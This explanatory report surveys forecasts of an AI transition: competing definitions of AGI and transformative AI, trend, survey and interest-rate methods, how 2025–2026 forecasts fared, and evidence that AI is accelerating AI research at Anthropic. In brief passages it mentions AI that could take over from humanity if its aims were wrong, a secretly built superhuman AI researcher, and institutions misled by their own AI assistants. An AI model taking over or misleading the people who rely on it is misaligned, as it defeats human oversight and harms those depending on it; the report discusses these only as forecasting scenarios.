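# When AI will transform science, the economy and society: forecasts for the next two decades and how to plan research around them

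## What is meant by an "AI transition"?

An AI transition is the stretch of years in which artificial intelligence (AI) changes how fast science advances, how the economy works and how society's main institutions run. It is usually compared to the Industrial Revolution, which also has no single date. Steam engines pumped water out of British mines for decades before most people's work or wages changed much. Many forecasters expect a transition of this kind to overlap with the years from 2026 to 2046, though it may be barely under way by 2046. That would still matter to anyone planning research that takes five to twenty years to produce results, because the results would arrive in a world with other tools and perhaps other needs. *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of planning scenarios from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), already treats a "profound impact by 2030" as clear and leaves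 open what form it will take.

The probability of the overlap depends on the size of the change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which a panel of AI experts compared the AI of 2040 with historical technologies. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, as a "technology of the century", 24% that it would rank with agriculture and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. Together, these give about a 70% chance of a change at least as large as electricity by 2040, but only 35% for one at least as large as agriculture, so "probably" is fair only for the smaller change.

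### Three dates

Even people who agree on the size of the change may have different dates in mind when they ask when it will happen. One is when an AI system can do the work, such as proposing and assessing drug candidates as well as a good pharmaceutical team. Another is when science speeds up, which requires many laboratories to use such systems and to run experiments fast enough to keep up with them. A third is when the economy and institutions change, with hospitals treating patients differently, firms reorganising and the effect showing up in national statistics.

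Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, similarly distinguish when a capability exists, when it is deployed in widely used products or workflows, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They point out that computer scientists mostly forecast the capability and economists mostly forecast the effects. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In an earlier case, US factories began to adopt electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will necessarily take as long, since software spreads over the internet almost at once and a capable enough system could help with its own rollout.

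METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with an excellent record on forecasting platforms), asking separately about the speed of AI progress and its effects on society (METR, 2025). One question was whether AI progress would run at three times its 2018–2024 pace for some two-year stretch before 2029. Others were about upheaval in society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The groups disagreed much more about upheaval. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Asking both groups to assume the acceleration did not close the gap. With only eighteen respondents these results are fragile, but they suggest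 that people can make fairly similar forecasts about the speed of AI progress and still disagree widely about its effects on society.

### Competing thresholds

The best-known threshold is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that in his personal view the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) observes that neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold.

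Researchers no longer agree on what "AGI" means. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser spoke to one researcher who dates AGI to the early large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, and to another who thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first. A stricter definition also puts the date much later. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a testable one: a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Four months before Astra, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

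The wording of a question can by itself change a forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two outcomes sound nearly the same. Some of the 69-year gap may reflect a real lag between what machines can do and what employers use them for, but a good part probably comes from how the questions were worded.

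The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wanted to set aside arguments about whether machines resemble human minds and look at consequences. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. A more detailed definition gave several ways to qualify:

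- AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of world wages, in 2016.
- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition itself.

A system could therefore count while lacking many human abilities, if it was good enough at a few that matter. Karnofsky put the chance at 10% or more within twenty years (by 2036).

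Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to set a very high bar. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that most people take the phrase to mean something like the much-discussed "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far smaller change. To show the difference, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these charts, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise notes that many effects people call transformative, such as AI's influence on how organisations work, fall far short of Karnofsky's standard.

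The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same term with a more practical and arguably lower bar. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he uses it to mean AI capable enough to bring civilisational change. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord, whose median date is 2038, chose this point because many plans need to produce results before it, and plans that mature afterwards will probably face major disruption. That makes it the most useful threshold for planning research, but the examples could happen at different times, since the rate of technological progress might double while nearly everyone still has a job.

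The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", uses milestones defined only by what AI can do. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a Superhuman AI Researcher as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI first takes over all of a company's coding. It then acquires the "research taste" to choose which experiments are worth running, which makes it a Superhuman AI Researcher. Later it outperforms experts in other fields too, and finally it reaches superintelligence, far beyond the best humans. In some of the group's simulations, the step from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence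 takes months. In others, the acceleration dies down and further progress has to wait for more computing power. In either case, a company could build a Superhuman AI Researcher in secret before there is any visible effect on medicine or wages.

Economists look for the transition in output. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) is the yearly percentage rise, after inflation, in the value of the goods and services an economy produces. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is economists' usual measure of technical progress. A country can raise its GDP for a while just by building data centres, even if its productivity does not rise. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often take "transformative" to mean a tenfold acceleration of growth. For a world economy growing at about 3% a year, that would be about 30%, though one public bet uses 15%.

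These thresholds could be crossed years apart. In one hypothetical future, a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2028, the pace of technological progress doubles in 2034, and machines can do most of the jobs of 2016 by 2045, but economic growth peaks at 8%, far below 30%. A forecaster who said "2028" and another who said "never" could both be right about that future, because they could be referring to different thresholds.

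Ord thinks forecasters should keep using these vague terms rather than forecast only what can be measured. He compares forecasters to hikers climbing a mountain into cloud. The haze thickens gradually, so the hikers can't name the step at which they entered the cloud, but the idea of being "inside the cloud" helped them plan the route and led them to rope themselves together for the stretch of poor visibility. The concept becomes much less useful only near the cloud's edge. Ord thinks AGI is about at that point now, which fits the argument over Astra. Transformative AI is still far enough away to plan around. However, nobody can cleanly score a vague forecast afterwards, so a date means little without the name of whoever set the threshold.

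### The order of the changes

Even a precise date for an AI transition leaves out what the world will look like by then. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that knowing which changes come early would be at least as useful for deciding what to do as knowing the timing, and sketches some possible sequences.

In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very fast, and superintelligent systems appear in a world much like today's. In a "turbocharged economy", AI drives growth and research across many fields for some time while research still needs humans. By the time AGI appears, people have learned through trial and error to handle AI agents, but many have lost their jobs and power may have shifted to different groups. In what Forethought calls "epistemics first", people build AI into how they find information,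 make decisions and coordinate. When later changes arrive, institutions are either much better informed or misled by their own AI assistants.

Different preparations make sense in each case. If the explosion is silent, preparing to automate safety research is especially important and most other preparation can wait. If the economy changes first, legal and technical rules for AI agents matter early. Forethought also thinks people can partly choose the order by investing in some technologies ahead of others.

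Many people who plan around AI assume the silent version without saying so. The argument for it is that if AI research automates itself quickly enough, other changes will have no time to spread first. Forethought finds this argument weak because technology rarely advances in large jumps and present systems already seem close to the kinds that could power important changes. But Forethought wrote eleven months before Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and the sooner one arrives, the less time other changes have to come first. In a turbocharged economy, a long research programme could adapt as its tools improved each year, whereas before a silent explosion the early years would look ordinary and then much of the plan could become obsolete at once.

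### How to read a probability forecast

Since nobody knows any of these dates, careful forecasters spread probability over many years. Picture a forecaster with ten counters, each worth 10%, who lays them on the years in which some milestone might arrive:

| Year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | After 2070, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
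| Running total | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028, although the forecaster gives only a 30% chance that the milestone will have arrived by the end of that year. The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%, here 2030. The 80% interval runs from 2027, when the cumulative probability reaches 10%, to 2050, when it reaches 90%. The distribution is skewed right, with a long tail of late dates, so the median is three years after the start of the interval but twenty years before its end. Most AI forecasts have this shape because a milestone cannot arrive before today but can be delayed almost indefinitely.

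A real forecast from early 2026 looks much the same. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a curve for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord describes it, the mode was 2028, with a 27% chance by then, the median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A headline would have said "four years". Ord's gloss is that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside even that range. (The group has since moved its dates earlier.)

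A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The panel also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, which is about 60% without it. The panel's unconditional even-odds date therefore falls after 2050 and before 2065, although multiplying medians gives only an approximation.

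Some forecasts also depend on what people decide to do. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A reader might give the 2027 forecast a 60% chance on that assumption, but also see a 25% chance that a slowdown would delay the milestone past 2027. That reader should put the unconditional chance at 45% (0.75 × 60%).

Conditional questions can also show what evidence would change people's minds. When METR asked its respondents to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress rose from 8% to 18%. The experts' median barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Much of the groups' disagreement was about whether AI would get that good in time, and little was about how much progress would speed up if it did.

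## How is its date forecast, and how well have past forecasts done?

Forecasters use four main methods to assign probabilities to possible dates. They extend a measured trend, model the resources that go into AI progress, ask experts or trained forecasters, or infer investors' beliefs from market prices. These methods overlap a good deal. Survey respondents have usually seen the trend charts, so agreement between a survey and a trend is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates.

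### Trends and models of inputs

The simplest method is to extrapolate the trend in a quantity that people have measured for some years, such as the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) or METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. This needs few assumptions and often works well over a year or two. But trends change speed, and somebody has to decide which point on the trend line counts as the milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite one would. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the ceiling of a leading benchmark within two years, and that test questions leak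 into training data.

Input models start from causes, such as computing power, spending on chips and the efficiency of algorithms. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model as influential. The model estimated how many computations a human brain performs each second and projected when computers would match it. Its median date for transformative AI was 2050, with a 10% chance before 2030 and a 20% chance after 2100. Two years later Cotra moved the median to 2040. Such a model can predict the growth of computing power exactly and still get the date wrong, because matching the brain's computation may be the wrong requirement.

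The AI Futures Project has the same difficulty with its own model, and has tried basing the requirement on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up engineers, and on company revenue. The model's forecast can also change sharply when one input does. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and Lifland and colleagues all thought 2027 likely.

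### Asking people

Surveys can draw on knowledge that no chart contains, but a headline date depends on the analysts' choices as well as the respondents' answers. In the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, each person gives three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's points and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls.

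Respondents may also answer a different question from the one readers have in mind. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a question that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Panellists in effect had to predict what the panel would later conclude about AI progress, but the organisers reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the progress itself. They have since corrected the wording and maintain that the main findings stand.

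The researcher surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and about 2060 in the 2022 survey. It fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT. Between the last two surveys, the date for the full automation of labour fell from 2164 to 2116. Ord, writing for Forethought, stresses that individual forecasts differed widely in both 2022 and 2023, so the medians did not represent a consensus.

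The fall was steeper on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. Its average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. To count as AGI under one of the site's questions, a single system must be able to pass a demanding Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), control robots and do well on tests of knowledge.

In the newest large survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2026, superforecasters gave a median of 2047 for AGI, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050 and on the same condition. The panel and the definition both differed from those used in 2023, so the result doesn't show that experts have become more cautious since then. Over nine months, the same people had raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. Even so, AI progress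 nearly overtook one of the experts' forecasts before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the deadline.

If forecasters make good use of evidence, their revisions should be hard to predict. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that many of them were slow to learn. But individual forecasters have revised in both directions. After 2023, Kokotajlo's dates moved later for a while, while those of Ege Erdil, who expects a much slower transition, moved earlier. Subtracting a few more years from today's median would be a crude way to correct for slow learning.

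Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve fairly soon, such as elections, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasting AI twenty years ahead. AI systems have probably matched superforecasters on a standard set of short-term questions (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). But the date of an AI transition is a highly unconventional question, and researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill fades as questions become less conventional (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

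### What interest rates can reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, unlike people who answer surveys. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore proposed looking at real interest rates, the return that lenders earn above inflation.

Their argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has less reason to put money aside, since an extra £100 will matter less then than it does now. If most people think this way, fewer want to lend and more want to borrow, so the interest rate has to rise until enough lenders come forward. The same happens if people expect to be dead in twenty years. Economists write this as

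r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption. The term ρ (rho) is how much people discount the future, including the yearly chance that they will not be alive to enjoy it. The term γ (gamma) measures how strongly they prefer to keep consumption even over time. Take ρ = 1% and γ = 1:

- With ordinary growth of 2%, the real rate is 1% + 2% = 3%.
- If people come to expect growth of 10%, it is 1% + 10% = 11%.
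- If they expect 2% growth but also a 5% chance of human extinction each year, ρ rises to 6% and the real rate is about 8%.

Expecting either good or bad outcomes from AI pushes interest rates up. That makes them easier to interpret than share prices, which might rise on hopes of profit but fall on fear of extinction. Even good news has an unclear effect on share prices, because higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits.

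In an earlier version, written as an essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared the theory with actual interest rates. At the end of 2022, real rates on both 10-year and 30-year US government bonds were 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the UK had sold a 50-year bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

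The theory has some support. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth tended to be faster in the decade or more after real interest rates were higher, although the periods overlap and four similar countries make a small sample. The evidence on extinction risk is more indirect. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

However, the formula above treats growth as certain. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth averages 10% for thirty years, and otherwise expect 2%. With the same ρ and γ, the 30-year rate is only about 3.3%. Even at a 50% chance it is about 5%, compared with 7% from simple averaging. A bond's payout is worth little to people who have become very rich, so high-growth futures add little to its price today. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of explosive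 growth, but they do little to show that investors rule it out.

Rates have since risen. In June 2025, *Let's take the long view on real yields* (Enna, 2025) recorded real yields of 1.99% on 10-year US bonds and 2.57% on 30-year bonds. According to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026), the 30-year real yield at auction was 2.973% by August 2026, the highest in nearly 25 years, and the 10-year real yield was 2.95% in December. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ordinary 10-year yields between February and September 2026 came from higher real rates, not from compensation for inflation.

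This is the direction we would expect from the argument, but AI may have little to do with it. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the year's rise mostly to an inflation shock. The level is also unremarkable, since the formula converts a real rate of 2.95% into expected growth of 1.95%, which is ordinary for a rich country. The formula gives just 0.6% for the end of 2022, which was too low even for a world without AI. Other forces, such as ageing populations saving for long retirements, probably held rates down. Changes in the rate may therefore be more informative than its level, and the 10-year rate has risen by about 1.35 percentage points since 2022. Even if AI caused the whole rise, investors would have raised their growth forecasts by only about one percentage point, far less than eight.

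### Bond yields around AI releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tried to isolate AI's effect on bond yields by studying 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released new models. Long-term yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors reasoned as Chow and colleagues suppose, impressive releases should have raised yields.

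Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus date for AGI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) around the time of release. The falls in yields were statistically significant only for the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. In the full sample, falls as large as those seen over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.04, after a correction for testing many bonds). Over 30 days on either side, the corrected p-value is 0.13, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker.

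Under the standard formula, these falls would mean that the average release made investors expect about 0.05 percentage points less growth a year, or think extreme outcomes less likely. Neither seems a natural response to good news about AI. If the effects added up, thirty releases over three years would have lowered expected annual growth by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that the standard formula leaves something out.

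It may leave out who gains. A worker who expects AI to take their job will save more, however fast the whole economy is growing. Caleb Maresca built a model along these lines, in which AI automates most human labour. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Yet in Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), where a household's wealth determines its share of future AI labour, expecting AI raises interest rates.

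Chow and colleagues had anticipated the point about inequality. They argued that rich investors count for more in asset prices, so even if only a minority gained, that minority's wish to spend early would dominate. They also doubted that 30% growth was possible without benefits across the whole economy. Low rates suggest disbelief in rapid growth if the people whose expectations set the price of safe bonds own a lot of AI-related shares, but are compatible with a firm belief in it if those people fear for their wages.

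There are other candidates. Wealthy people who profit from AI may save most of their gains, increasing the supply of loans. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, making US government debt safer and lowering its yield. Investors may also be uncertain and save as a precaution. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If much of it came as new goods, such as treatments that add healthy years, people might want to save to afford them.

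*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Björkegren, finds that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of models whose weights anyone can download. None of the explanations above obviously accounts for this difference. A real interest rate of 8% would be a striking sign that investors expected something dramatic, but a rate of 3% is consistent with most of the possibilities.

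### How the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 turned out

Forecasts about the 2030s cannot be scored yet, but many shorter ones can. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups, and with Todd's own. Most were too slow:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
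| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Software task length that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: median about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with formal validation still to come |

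Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were well above the average but still far too low. Of the five formal forecasts that Todd scored, three were within the stated range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

The maths result is the most dramatic. The December 2024 survey had over 1,000 respondents, all published at leading AI conferences. If the September solution holds up, their median forecast was off by nearly three decades. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 60% in its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

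Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and Todd thinks they weren't far off. When they predicted something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. The scenario "AI 2027", which many readers thought extreme, also did well, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace.

These misses are correlated. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Many forecasts, including Todd's, assumed a rate between the slower and faster trends. When the faster trend continued, nearly all of them missed, so the table shows something closer to one or two large surprises than to five. Todd also admits to misreading benchmark scores. At the bottom of the scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, since both double the score. A forecast of two more points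 next year will therefore be far too low.

Moreover, "almost everyone" leaves out people who were following AI closely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses an AI Digest survey in which 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected human-level AI soon, forecast AI test scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a test of cybersecurity skills (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high for a test of fixing real software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

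In that survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted last year's scores no better than those who expected it later, and if anything slightly worse. An accurate forecast of those scores is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's long-range dates.

### Do the same errors apply to the economy?

If forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, they may have underestimated economic change as well. The few forecasts that can now be checked suggest that they underestimated spending on AI and, to a lesser extent, its use. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey, who were more bullish than almost anyone, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Even "AI 2027"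 had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a test score because customers had to decide that the product was worth paying for. Forecasts of revenue can still be too high, though, and Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove to be.

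Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Some of the boldest public predictions about work have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions as misses, including claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the most attention-grabbing claims, so its failure rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters. Still, these predictions erred by expecting change too soon, the opposite of the error in benchmark forecasts.

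Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in Kokotajlo's older scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo thinks this will matter more from now on, because politics and the economy increasingly shape what happens with AI, and extrapolating straight trend lines helps much less in predicting them.

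AI revenue could beat forecasts without visibly affecting growth, because $100 billion a year is only about a thousandth of world output. Forecasters could be wrong about revenue by a factor of two and still be right about GDP, though that would stop being true within a few years if revenue kept multiplying at its recent rate. No long-range forecast of AI-driven growth has come due yet, but forecasts of adoption can be tested sooner. In its first report, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected workers to use AI in 18% of working hours by 2030, about three times the share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025.

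## How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

The earliest dates for an AI transition depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up further. Even if this loop is weak, AI could catch up with human researchers within a few years on its present trend, but it would take much longer to go far beyond them. If the loop is strong, AI could go far beyond them soon after catching up. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months.

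In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) therefore asks separately how soon AI will fully automate AI research and whether progress will keep accelerating after that. We can learn a lot from evidence about the first question but little about the second.

### When the loop accelerates

Imagine a company with a fixed stock of chips, where AI does all the research. Its software efficiency is how much AI capability it gets from each unit of computation. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research work. But good ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each time the total research work done so far doubles, efficiency doubles r times.

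One doubling of efficiency then takes a 2^(1/r)-fold increase in cumulative input, and the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last. The company has twice as much labour to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months:

- With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. After six doublings, the doubling time has fallen to three months.
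- With r = 1, every doubling takes six months.
- With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. After four doublings, the doubling time has risen to a year.

With r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to about four and a half years, at which point the formula predicts infinite efficiency. Some physical limit must stop the process before then, so the formula can only describe the early part.

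A shortage of computing power makes acceleration harder, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of each. If the company buys no more chips, doubling its labour raises output by only 41%. With r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency now takes 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress slows. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2. If labour can't substitute for experiments at all, extra researchers add nothing once every chip is busy.

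Buying more chips helps, but AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. At OpenAI, the heaviest users of coding agents run up computing bills of up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice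 as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow just before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look larger than it is.

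Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise progress at the old pace. The internal models released to staff since then make a lasting change in pace more likely.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

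In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so it is weaker evidence than measured output. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

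OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

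1. A model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Since training compute is not growing faster than before, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has surged, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
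3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold increase.

This would be like giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would have to coordinate and would often duplicate each other's work. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. It depends heavily on the second step, because a smaller increase would be enough if labour mattered more than experiments.

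### Time horizons

METR's other November study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested public models on set tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour and the doubling time was about seven months.

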